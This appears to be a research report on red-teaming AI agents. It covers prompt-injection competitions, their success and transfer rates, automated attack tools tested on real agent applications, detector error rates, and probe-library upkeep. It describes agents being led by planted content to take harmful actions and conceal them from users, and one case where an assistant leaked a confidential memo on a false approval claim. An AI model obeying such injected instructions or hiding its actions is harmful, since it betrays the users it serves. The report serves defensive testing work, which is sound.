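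Google said at the launch that it had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports over about two years. These payments show that outsiders find problems worth paying for. But the total doesn't show how many reports were wrong and how many were duplicates, and a library would need both figures to plan its triage. The older browser programmes are still much better documented than the programmes for agents.

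### What a library should pay for

The case for rewards is strongest when a project lacks contributors. Outsiders found about a quarter of the patched flaws in two browsers whose makers already employed security experts, and curl's rewards brought in reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a modest price. Rewards can also help a project compete with other buyers. Herr and colleagues point out that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a vulnerability than the software's maker, but an honest researcher may accept less if the alternative is no payment.

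Building an agent probe is slow, and volunteers who enjoy finding an attack may not enjoy building the rest of the probe. Paying only for complete, working probes could motivate them to finish the dull parts.

The case against rewards is that AI has made reports easy to write but not equally easy to check. With a reward of $1,150 and a confirmed rate of 5%, an average submission earns about $57 if none of the real ones is a duplicate. Someone who can generate a submission in five minutes will find that very attractive even though 19 out of 20 are worthless, but maintainers have to read all 20. Paying only for confirmed reports doesn't solve this, because curl's bounty already worked that way.

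Charging a small fee to submit would discourage weak reports. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because handling international payments and refunds creates work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A fee would be even harder to justify for a library that asks people to contribute for free.

Even without rewards, people may contribute because they want a better tool, a reputation, or a chance to show what the scanners they sell can do. The security company Aisle has reported 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group, and its staff have also written several dozen code changes. But commercial contributors choose what to look for, and a firm that sells protection against prompt injection has little reason to write probes for endless retry loops.

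Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, and his workload supports this. If the team needed only half an hour to judge each report, one report a day would take less than 200 hours a year. He was spending almost all his working days on reports, so either judging them takes much longer than that or most of the work comes afterwards. More rewards for reports wouldn't add any developer time for this work.

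Paying for fixes is a possible compromise. Many of the OSS Scanner reports came with a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. Paying for patches that maintainers accept would at least attract people who complete the fix. A probe library could likewise pay people to repair probes that no longer reach the agent, which is useful work that earns little recognition.

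Paid maintainers would read the queue faster, but they wouldn't replace outside searchers, because they might all look for failures in the same places. If valid submissions are waiting for weeks, the next dollar should go to maintainers for triage and repair, because another reward would only lengthen the queue. If the queue is short and nobody has sent in a probe for something like an agent's long-term memory, a reward for that gap is likely to be worth the money.

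## What public competitions to break agents have found

A public competition to break agents lasts a few weeks, and its organisers decide in advance which agents people may attack and what harm counts as a success. A bug bounty, by contrast, stays open and lets researchers choose what to look for. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for the large AI developers, has run the two best-documented competitions. They show that a crowd can produce thousands of working attacks in a month, but they are much weaker evidence of how many new failures it can find.

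### The 2025 challenge

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge with the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built from 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed in each of the 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and entrants had to get it to reveal another patient's record.

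AI judges gave quick verdicts, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government institutes. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The organisers divided successes by user sessions, which gives a higher average of 12.7%, probably because a session can include several attempts. By that measure, instructions planted in content succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests to the agent 5.7%.

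The organisers also tested whether successful attacks worked on models other than their original targets. Between 15% and 50% did, according to Zou, one of the organisers, in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked on other models most often, and models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

The organisers built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, with at most five for each combination of model and scenario. The maximum possible was 4,840, so entrants had found nearly five good attacks for almost every combination. Some developers now use the benchmark to test models before release. VentureBeat found in a mid-2026 comparison that Anthropic reported results on it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta used other tests or published no results for planted instructions.

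Results on such a benchmark depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rate on a set of strong Gray Swan attacks as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would reach 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The reported rate after 100 attempts is much lower, so the model probably resists nearly all of these attacks in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, a difference hidden by an average over all scenarios.

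### The competition on planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, which lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. Its results came out in March 2026. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as a shop's or a hospital's software in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in eight.

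Each attempt went like this:

1. The entrant saw a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task, and knew exactly which harmful action to bring about.
2. The entrant wrote text for one fixed place in something the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page.
3. The agent took one turn, in which it could use several tools.
4. If the result looked promising, the entrant submitted it for judging.

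In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user. For example, an assistant sorting emails might mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios, and a model scored the final reply for concealment. The other two scenarios relied on the model's score alone.

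Entrants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The organisers left four pilot scenarios out of these rates. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of the other 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score on a test of scientific knowledge, yet one failed almost twice as often as the other.

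Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution. To reduce bias, the organisers hid the models' names and presented the models to each entrant in a different order. Most models were tested by between 130 and 160 people.

### Thousands of successes, far fewer discoveries

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates with MD5, a formula that turns a text into a short fingerprint. They deleted an attack if another on the same model and scenario had the same fingerprint. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, so the 8,648 successful attacks that remained may include many slight rewordings. A text that works on two models also counts twice. They published only the totals after this step, so we don't know how many exact copies they removed.

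A search for near-copies found that one person had submitted 63 successful attacks built from the same template. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other templates also came from one person each. Classification by a model, with a manual check, grouped all the attempts into only 27 strategies, and each attempt used four on average.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end of the competition. Copying probably explains this too. Each new discovery on a fixed target usually takes more attempts than the last, but an entrant who reuses one good template can keep succeeding at a steady rate without discovering anything else. For two models, successes rose much faster when entrants found templates that worked widely.

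The Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026, had the same problem. Entrants submitted programs that attacked or defended agents. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, an analysis by one of the organisers, grouped 1,433 winning attacks and found that many used the same technique in different settings. For example, an attack on an expense system and one on a warehouse's ordering system could use the same technique with almost no words in common.

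Counting attack texts can even reward the contributor whose collection is less useful for defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other failed on 11. With only 40 tasks, a gap of that size could be luck, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to both tools measuring variety by wording, which led them to keep rewriting a few attacks that worked.

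The organisers also limited what entrants could discover by choosing all 41 harmful actions beforehand. Entrants found new ways of causing those actions, which is useful for testing a defence, but they couldn't win a prize for a kind of harm that wasn't on the list. For a library meant to cover new failure modes, the organisers' list may matter more than the thousands of attacks.

### Which attacks work on other models

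To test whether attacks that worked on one model would also work on others, Dziemian and colleagues first selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 2,679 attacks on 41 behaviours, the harmful actions that entrants had to bring about. Nine for every combination would have been about 4,600. Much of the shortfall is due to the robust models. The selection included only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

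They then ran the whole set once on each of the 13 models and on two others, leaving out the screen-based attacks for models that couldn't process images. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The set included 44 attacks that had already worked on Opus, and at least half of them worked again. Without those 44, the success rate on Opus was below 2%.

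Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. Those that beat Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Those that beat Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they did much better on weaker models. The figures for Opus come from only 44 attacks, but the same pattern appeared in the 2025 challenge.

An attack that beats a robust model will probably work on most other agents too, so a maintainer can learn more from one such attack than from many that beat a weak model. A volunteer who develops probes on a cheap open-weight model may end up with a collection that every leading agent passes.

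The reruns also show how unreliable a single test is. Many attacks that had succeeded against a model failed when the organisers repeated them on that same model. Because each attack ran only once per model, an attack that "didn't transfer" may have failed by chance.

### What the organisers published and what they kept

The release policy gives different people different amounts of the data:

| Recipient | What they receive |
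|---|---|
| Everyone | The evaluation kit without the attacks, plus 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL |
| Researchers who ask | An evaluation on the full benchmark |
| Participating AI companies | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| The British and American government institutes | All the data |

The kit is valuable to an open library because it contains the scenarios and the code for judging them, which take a volunteer much longer to build than an attack takes to write. Anyone can write new attacks and run them on any model.

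The 95 published attacks are less useful, because the organisers chose ones that hadn't worked on any closed model. A library that added them would find no failures in any of the competition's closed models. Maintainers could still use them to check their test setup. If they run the attacks on Qwen3 VL and the detector finds no failures, something is probably wrong with the setup.

Withholding the rest also means that maintainers of open libraries can't tell whether a volunteer's probe repeats an attack the organisers already have. Nor can they reword the withheld attacks to check whether a company has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the original text. The policy sets no date for publication, whereas OSS-Fuzz normally publishes a bug within 90 days.

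But publishing everything would have been dangerous. Anyone could have copied the 44 attacks that beat Opus and had a good chance of success against agents built on any of the other models. Developers can fix many software bugs in a few days, but they can't fix a model's tendency to follow planted instructions that quickly, so a 90-day limit might have left users exposed.

Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train on the benchmark, though the protection is incomplete. Under the sharing rule, Anthropic would receive 1,294 of the 2,679 benchmark attacks (48%), 337 because they beat its own models and another 957 because they beat open-weight ones. If Anthropic trains on them, its later scores will be less informative.

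Microsoft, by contrast, put the dataset from its own contest on planted instructions online, as *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes. A library can reuse that data freely, but so can attackers and the people who assemble training data.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even if nobody has trained on it, a benchmark made from last year's attacks has another weakness, because its attacks are fixed and real attackers change their approach when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences. Against two of them, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The developers of a third defence had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

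They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the participants broke every one and the automated search broke 69%. A single success by any participant was enough, so this compares a whole crowd with one program, and an average participant may well have done worse than the search.

That result dates from October 2025, and programs have probably caught up somewhat since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models are also better attackers, and models have improved a great deal in a year. A library's maintainers could benefit too, because they can run an attacking program far more often than they can assemble 500 people.

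Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the planted-instructions competition, and 16% of the benchmark attacks worked on it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model seems more robust. But nobody had spent three weeks adapting attacks to it, so determined attackers could probably achieve a success rate well above 16%.

Even a long run of failed attacks on one agent is weak evidence that it is safe. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an open challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed, and warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like those already tried, so a new method could succeed more often.

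Fixed probes can catch an old weakness that returns, but they can't show that an agent will withstand people who are trying to break it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the American institute CAISI, therefore describes competitions as most valuable for models that already resist known attacks.

### More frequent competitions, fewer able entrants

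Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat their competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan has held it more often than planned, with a first edition in late 2025 and others in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from one of the sponsors. This is good evidence that organisers with money and staff can renew their tests several times a year.

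In October, Gray Swan started its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week until November 2. The targets included both models and the software that companies put around them in real products. On August 31, the security company CrowdStrike announced *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a $100,000 contest in manipulating agents.

However, competitions may run short of skilled attackers. The best attacker on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson thinks it would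 be shrinking without a lot of work to keep people engaged. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

Membership figures also overstate how many people do the work. In the competition with 464 participants, the 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. A volunteer library that drew on the same community would depend on a few dozen people, who could be paid for the same work elsewhere.

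### How the format shapes the results

Prizes affect which attacks people look for. If an organiser pays for the number of successes, entrants benefit from reusing one template in as many scenarios as possible. Prizes for being first encourage exploration, but only until somebody claims them. A library could instead reward the first attack of each new kind, though someone would have to judge what counts as new.

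The low cost per success partly reflects this copying. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge paid less than $3 in prizes for each success and the planted-instructions competition less than $5, compared with more than $1,000 for a typical vulnerability in Chrome or curl. But a browser maker pays once for each flaw, while a competition may count the same weakness hundreds of times.

Simplified environments can distort results in either direction. Dziemian and colleagues let entrants see the whole conversation, asked companies to turn off their extra filters, and disabled step-by-step reasoning for most models. These choices probably made the agents easier to break than in real use. But attackers had only one turn, and a success that the user could have noticed usually didn't count. The success rates are good for comparing models under the same conditions, but they don't predict how often attacks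 succeed in practice.

The realism of a scenario may greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In many scenarios, a model or a stored file supplied the tools' responses, while the coding scenarios used transcripts of real work. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents and 4.8% of attempts on agents with simulated tools. Coding agents may be better trained against such attacks, but the artificial settings could also have made the other agents look weaker than they are.

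Submissions to a competition can also come in a burst. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest to make a bank's payment agent send money to a forbidden recipient. It was open from March to August 2026, but 4,272 of its 4,371 attacks arrived in the first week. Nobody claimed the $5,000 top prize. The hardest level may have been secure, or most people may have stopped trying before anyone found a way through.

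Competitions can handle such bursts because they define in advance what counts as a failure. Programs and models judged the 67,634 submissions to the planted-instructions competition while entrants waited. People would have needed almost 34,000 hours to do this, at half an hour per submission. The maintainers of an open library could do the same by building the scenarios and oracles themselves and asking volunteers only for attacks. This would save a great deal of triage, but it would limit submissions to failures the maintainers had already thought of.

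None of these competitions covers accidents, because entrants win by attacking agents, but accidents account for a good part of the documented harm. A competition could offer a prize for an ordinary task that leads an agent to do damage without any hostile instructions. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of a file. Judging would be harder, because entrants would have a reason to write tasks so misleading that a careful person would also get them wrong.

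## How well open red-teaming tools find failures in real agent applications

Few maintainers can afford to run a competition. Most people who test an agent will instead use an automated red-teaming tool, which writes and delivers attacks by itself. The most detailed comparison of such tools on agents is GreyZone, which Zhou and colleagues at the National University of Singapore published in November 2026 without company funding.

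The four tools tested were PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and a red-teaming agent from the security company Dreadnode. The first three are open source. Dreadnode publishes the underlying code, but using its agent requires access to the company's platform. The tests didn't include garak, so the results apply more to tools that write new attacks than to libraries that replay stored ones.

### The GreyZone test

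Zhou and colleagues used ten open-source applications that other people had built, so an attack had to get past each application's own permissions and workflow, though the researchers simulated some outside services, such as the stock market behind a trading agent. They wrote 46 scenarios, each with a specific harm for the tool to cause.

At the start of each run, the tool received a description of the harm and the ways it was allowed to reach the agent. If it could talk to the agent, it could send up to ten messages and adapt to the replies. If it had to plant text in something the agent would read, it got only one try. An oracle then checked the application's records. Each tool attempted each scenario three times, for 552 runs in all.

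The organisers named the harms in advance, as in the competitions, so GreyZone measures only whether a tool can cause a known kind of failure in an unfamiliar application.

| Tool | Successful runs, out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios covered, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

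A tool covered a scenario if it succeeded at least once in three runs. Getting the application to leak one of several protected facts also counted as a success, and only 25 of Promptfoo's 35 successes earned full credit, compared with 29 of PyRIT's. The differences are too small to rank the tools with any confidence. Dreadnode's score, which gives partial credit for partial leaks, ranged from 8.5 to 12.5 out of 46 across its three runs.

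The four tools succeeded in 18 scenarios between them. All four succeeded in 12 scenarios, two tools succeeded in another two, and only one tool succeeded in each of the remaining four. Those last four were lucky finds, with only one success in 12 runs of each scenario. In seven scenarios, every run succeeded, whichever tool was used.

Coverage varied enormously between applications:

| Application | Agent's job | Scenarios covered | Average seconds per run, lowest to highest tool |
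|---|---|---|---|
| ZerePy | Social media and cryptocurrency payments | 4 of 4 | 24–731 |
| Inbox Zero | Email | 3 of 3 | 174–273 |
| Clawith | Office assistance | 4 of 5 | 130–252 |
| Commonly | Team chat | 4 of 6 | 72–107 |
| Letta Code | Programming | 1 of 3 | 147–180 |
| Shopware | Buying and selling in an online shop | 1 of 5 | 27–70 |
| Alpaca | Trading shares | 1 of 6 | 6–15 |
| Banking Assistant | Account questions and payments | 0 of 2 | 24–79 |
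| Smart Home | Controlling household devices | 0 of 6 | 6–22 |
| kubectl-ai | Managing clusters of servers | 0 of 6 | 3–15 |

The tools found no failures in the 14 banking, smart-home and server scenarios, where a real failure could empty an account or unlock a front door.

### One attack that worked and one that didn't

Zhou and colleagues describe an attack in which Promptfoo posed as an ordinary member of a group chat in Clawith and tried to get a confidential memo about a company takeover. The group's assistant refused several times, but then accepted the member's unsupported claim that a project lead had approved the request. It asked a second agent, which held the memo, for the contents without mentioning the dispute. The second agent supplied them, and the assistant posted them to the group.

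In another attack, Promptfoo posed as a developer's colleague and spent ten messages trying to make the coding agent Letta Code reveal a secret key. The agent agreed to run a connection test and report the resulting error, which Promptfoo used as a pretext to ask for the key again. None of the agent's replies contained the key.

Both examples differ from Promptfoo's usual results. It failed to get the memo in all three counted runs, so the successful attack came from an extra run. In the scenario with the secret key, two of its three counted runs extracted a credential. A maintainer who ran each attack once could easily have concluded that the memo was exposed and the key was safe, when the counted runs suggest the opposite.

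### Whether more tools would find more

The overlap between the tools allows a rough estimate of how many scenarios similar tools could eventually cover. The estimate uses Chao2, the unseen-species estimator introduced earlier, and treats each tool as one sample. It is this report's own calculation from the counts Zhou and colleagues published.

With m samples, the full formula is

Ŝ = S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

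The factor (m − 1)/m is practically 1 for a library with 1,000 submissions, but it is 3/4 for four tools. Here S is 18, Q₁ is the four scenarios that one tool covered, and Q₂ is the two that exactly two tools covered:

Ŝ = 18 + (3/4) × 4² / (2 × 2) = 21

A version that corrects for bias in small samples replaces Q₁²/(2Q₂) with Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/(2(Q₂ + 1)) and gives 19.5. One could also treat each tool's three passes through the scenarios as separate samples, for 12 samples in total. Four scenarios then appear in exactly one sample and none in exactly two, and the estimate is 23.5.

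On these figures, more tools of the same kind would cover about two to six more scenarios and leave more than 20 uncovered. The raw counts are consistent with this estimate. A single pass by one tool succeeded in about 11 scenarios on average, three passes by one tool covered 12 to 15, and all 12 passes together covered 18.

But four tools are a small sample, and they are not independent. All of them used GPT models to write their attacks. Dreadnode also includes some of PyRIT's methods for rewording prompts, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a paper on the product by three company employees. Tools that miss the same failures will also tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimate too low for a tool that works differently. The calculation is therefore a reason to look for a different kind of attacker, but it doesn't suggest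 that the other scenarios are safe.

### Safe agents or weak tools

A failed attack may mean that the agent is robust or that the tool is bad at attacking it. GreyZone can't fully separate these explanations, but there are several reasons to suspect that the tools are at fault.

The first reason is that the tools tried so little. In Alpaca, Smart Home and kubectl-ai, every tool averaged less than 22 seconds per run, and together they covered one of 18 scenarios. In the other seven applications, they covered 17 of 28. Part of the time difference comes from waiting for replies in a conversation, but trying to plant text only once must have reduced coverage. People who attack agents in competitions also fail most of the time, and succeed because they can make thousands of attempts.

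More tries would have been cheap. PyRIT used about 12,000 tokens (the units companies use to bill for models) per run, which cost at most two cents at GPT-4.1 mini's price. A hundred tries at all 46 scenarios would cost less than $90, excluding the cost of the agent's own model and the time needed to reset the applications.

Some attacks were also poorly targeted. In the invoice attack described earlier, Promptfoo's instructions stated that the assistant had to ask for confirmation before paying, but the note Promptfoo wrote did not try to get around this requirement.

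The choice of attacker model may matter more than the choice of tool. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the same automated search with two models writing the attacks. Attacks designed to be reused across many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of tests when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. Against a small open-weight model, the rates were 10.7% and 45.2%.

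An attacker model may also refuse to attack. 37% of GPT-5-mini's results were empty before Hofer and colleagues changed its instructions. Sometimes the model produced a properly formatted attack that warned the target not to trust it. A tool that doesn't report such refusals could give an agent a clean result after barely attacking it. Zhou and colleagues chose GPT models partly because some newer models may decline to write attacks.

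The tools failed in all 168 runs on the 14 banking, smart-home and server scenarios. If those runs were independent, the tools' average success rate was probably below 2%. So these agents resisted this level of effort, perhaps because of ordinary safeguards such as the confirmation step. But each scenario had only 12 runs, and 12 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%.

The agents ran on small and fairly old models. Alpaca and Shopware used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other eight applications used GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. Current models may resist these attacks better, but they can also write better attacks, so today's success rate is hard to guess.

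*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. The researchers built 1,600 test cases and ran them on four agent systems in real use, including Codex and Claude Code. Like GreyZone, they judged the results from tool calls and the state of the application. The average attack success rate reached 93.9% when the attacker controlled both the user's messages and some of what the agent's tools returned, and could adapt over several turns.

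Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacker's access. An outsider who can leave one product review has far less power than someone who writes the user's requests and also tampers with tool outputs. Neither 25% nor 94% is the failure rate of agents in general, so a library that publishes such a figure should state what access the attacker had.

### How often detectors are wrong

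GreyZone supplied its own oracles, but people who run these tools on their own agents usually rely on the tools' detectors. *AMT-X* (2026) criticises both PyRIT and garak for using generic scorers with a single judge.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming harness that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase, and the detector counted them as successes because they contained it.

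The damage from such mistakes depends on how often attacks really work. If a share π of attacks succeed, and the detector flags a share η of the successes and a share φ of the failures, then the share of its alarms that are real is

precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* estimates that typical pattern-matching detectors flag roughly 90% of successful attacks (η = 0.9) and 30% of failed ones (φ = 0.3). At those rates, half of the alarms are real when 25% of attacks succeed, but only 14% are real when 5% succeed. In the second case, a maintainer has to read about seven alarms to find each real failure. The same detector therefore becomes less useful as an agent becomes safer, which is a problem for any library that keeps its detectors while agents improve.

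Hofer and colleagues made a similar measurement with a model as the judge, comparing its verdicts with checks of what the agent had actually done. The judge flagged every attack that succeeded, but only 52.3% of the attacks it flagged had succeeded on the small open-weight model, and 29.4% on GPT-5. The perfect recall is less impressive than it sounds, because their figures imply that the judge flagged about 98% of all attacks on the small model. It judged the agent's first response, and many agents that seemed willing to carry out the attack never completed it.

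Detectors also disagree with each other. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight of them to the same 1,040 replies from two older chat models. A human reader had marked 48 of the replies as successful attacks. Four of the detectors did as follows:

| Detector | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
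| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

The choice of detector affected which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama 2's replies and 1.9% of Llama 3's as successful attacks, while OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Some of the disagreement was error, since OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm, since OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation and so missed many fake news stories that the human reader counted. A model whose instructions stated the criteria for harm agreed most closely with the human reader.

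Open-source scanners were already misjudging attacks in 2024. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four chat models and checked over a thousand replies by hand. In the worst case, a detector misjudged 37% of attacks. One garak detector missed a successful attack because the reply left out a colon. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so these error rates may not hold for current versions. A maintainer could still check a sample of replies by hand in the same way.

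Human labellers make mistakes too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated detector with human labels and found 84 disagreements. Reviewers who couldn't see either verdict relabelled those replies and agreed with the detector in 18 cases, about one in five. They reviewed only disagreements, so they didn't see replies that both the detector and the first human labeller had misjudged.

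Checking records doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined tests of ordinary computer tasks and found wrong verdicts in 10 of 57 sampled cases from OSWorld and 5 of 23 from WebArena, because the check missed a completed task or the task was impossible. It found no wrong verdicts in 24 cases from WorkArena, which also uses programmed checks of the application's state. Well-written oracles can evidently be very reliable, but they need to be tested. A probe library's oracle could similarly miss a harm if the agent causes it in a way the oracle's author didn't expect.

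### Letting an agent run the tests

Much of the work in using these tools is choosing attacks, connecting them to the target and sorting the results. Microsoft's AI Red Team reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that it had used PyRIT to move from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. The next step is to have an agent run the tools.

Dheekonda and colleagues claim that Dreadnode's agent cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. An operator described the goals in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, wrote the code and ran it. It made 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% reportedly succeeded.

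That number matches the 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and another 20 were partial ones. The other 152 findings must therefore be responses classified as refusals in the same results. The same model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged them. The target was a chat model with no tools to misuse, and its failures consisted of producing forbidden text.

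In GreyZone, where independent researchers checked what real applications had done, Dreadnode succeeded in 25.4% of runs, the same rate as PyRIT and Promptfoo. It was the fastest of the four tools, averaging 68 seconds per run while the others averaged 120 or more, mainly because it was much faster in ZerePy.

The platform probably does save time, although the estimate that the work would otherwise take weeks comes from the seller. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also say that automated judges make mistakes, and their platform lets people correct the verdicts. If one operator can produce hundreds of findings in an afternoon, those corrections could easily take longer than the attacks.

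An agent could also do some of the checking. Microsoft's *RedCodeAgent* attacks coding agents, records which methods have worked, and combines existing tools to suit each target. It also runs the resulting code in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see what it does. It therefore relies less on a model to judge the reply, at least for harms that show up when the code runs.

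## How long new agent failures take to reach public libraries

The tools in GreyZone started with a specified harm to cause. A failure that nobody has described yet can't reach a library until people notice it, publish it and write a probe for it. Volunteers with access to the agent can sometimes notice the failure themselves. When an agent fails inside a company, they have to wait for the company to disclose the failure.

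### Who owns the libraries and writes the probes

garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all depend on a large company. Leon Derczynski, a professor in Copenhagen, developed garak in 2023, and it has been on NVIDIA's public GitHub page since November 2024, according to Wikiwand's *Garak (software)*. NVIDIA has promised long-term contributions and also runs garak's probes inside its own product NeMo Auditor, as the consultancy page Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* notes. PyRIT belongs to Microsoft.

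Promptfoo began as a start-up in 2024. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, put the team at 23 people and thanked two venture capital firms for their support. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents. OpenAI (2026) has also recommended Promptfoo to users of its Evals product, which it is winding down.

OpenAI therefore owns a tool that tests OpenAI's agents. Its staff, unlike volunteers, could write a probe for a failure months before the public hears about it. They might also be reluctant to publish a test that their employer's product fails. The open licence offers some protection, since anyone can copy the code and add the missing probe.

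AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, counted 71 contributors to garak in early 2026 and 117 to PyRIT. These totals don't show who writes the probes, because someone who corrects a typo counts as a contributor.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests* lists 61 different proposed changes to garak from mid-2025. Derczynski, Jeffrey Martin and Erick Galinkin, who all co-wrote the garak paper, made 27 of them. Two more came from an account with NVIDIA in its name, so outsiders made at most 32, or 52%, and probably fewer. Only a handful of the 61 were for new probes. Several of those were still open after two weeks to three months, including a set of jailbreaks that its contributor had already submitted twice.

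Promptfoo's attacks come even more clearly from insiders. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of promptfoo* credits nine new attack plugins from 2025 to named people. Webster and D'Angelo wrote five, and three other regular contributors wrote the remaining four. First-time contributors mostly added connections to AI models, fixed small bugs or improved the documentation, which doesn't add new failures to the library.

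Some of garak's contributors may also have waited a long time for an answer. The project had 351 open items in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which on GitHub normally means both problem reports and proposed changes. Its maintainers later added a program that automatically closes neglected items, except important ones, so a drop in the number of open items would not prove that anyone had dealt with them.

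### How often new probes come out

A finished probe reaches most users only with the next release. These are some of the known dates:

| Library | Dated releases | Tests aimed at agents' tools or memory |
|---|---|---|
| garak | 0.14.0 in February, 0.15.0 in May, 0.16.0 in August and 0.17.0 in September 2026 | A probe that attacks an agent's tools, from May 2026 |
| PyRIT | 0.11.0 in February, 1.0.0 on July 24 and 1.1.0 on September 4, 2026 | No clear starting date |
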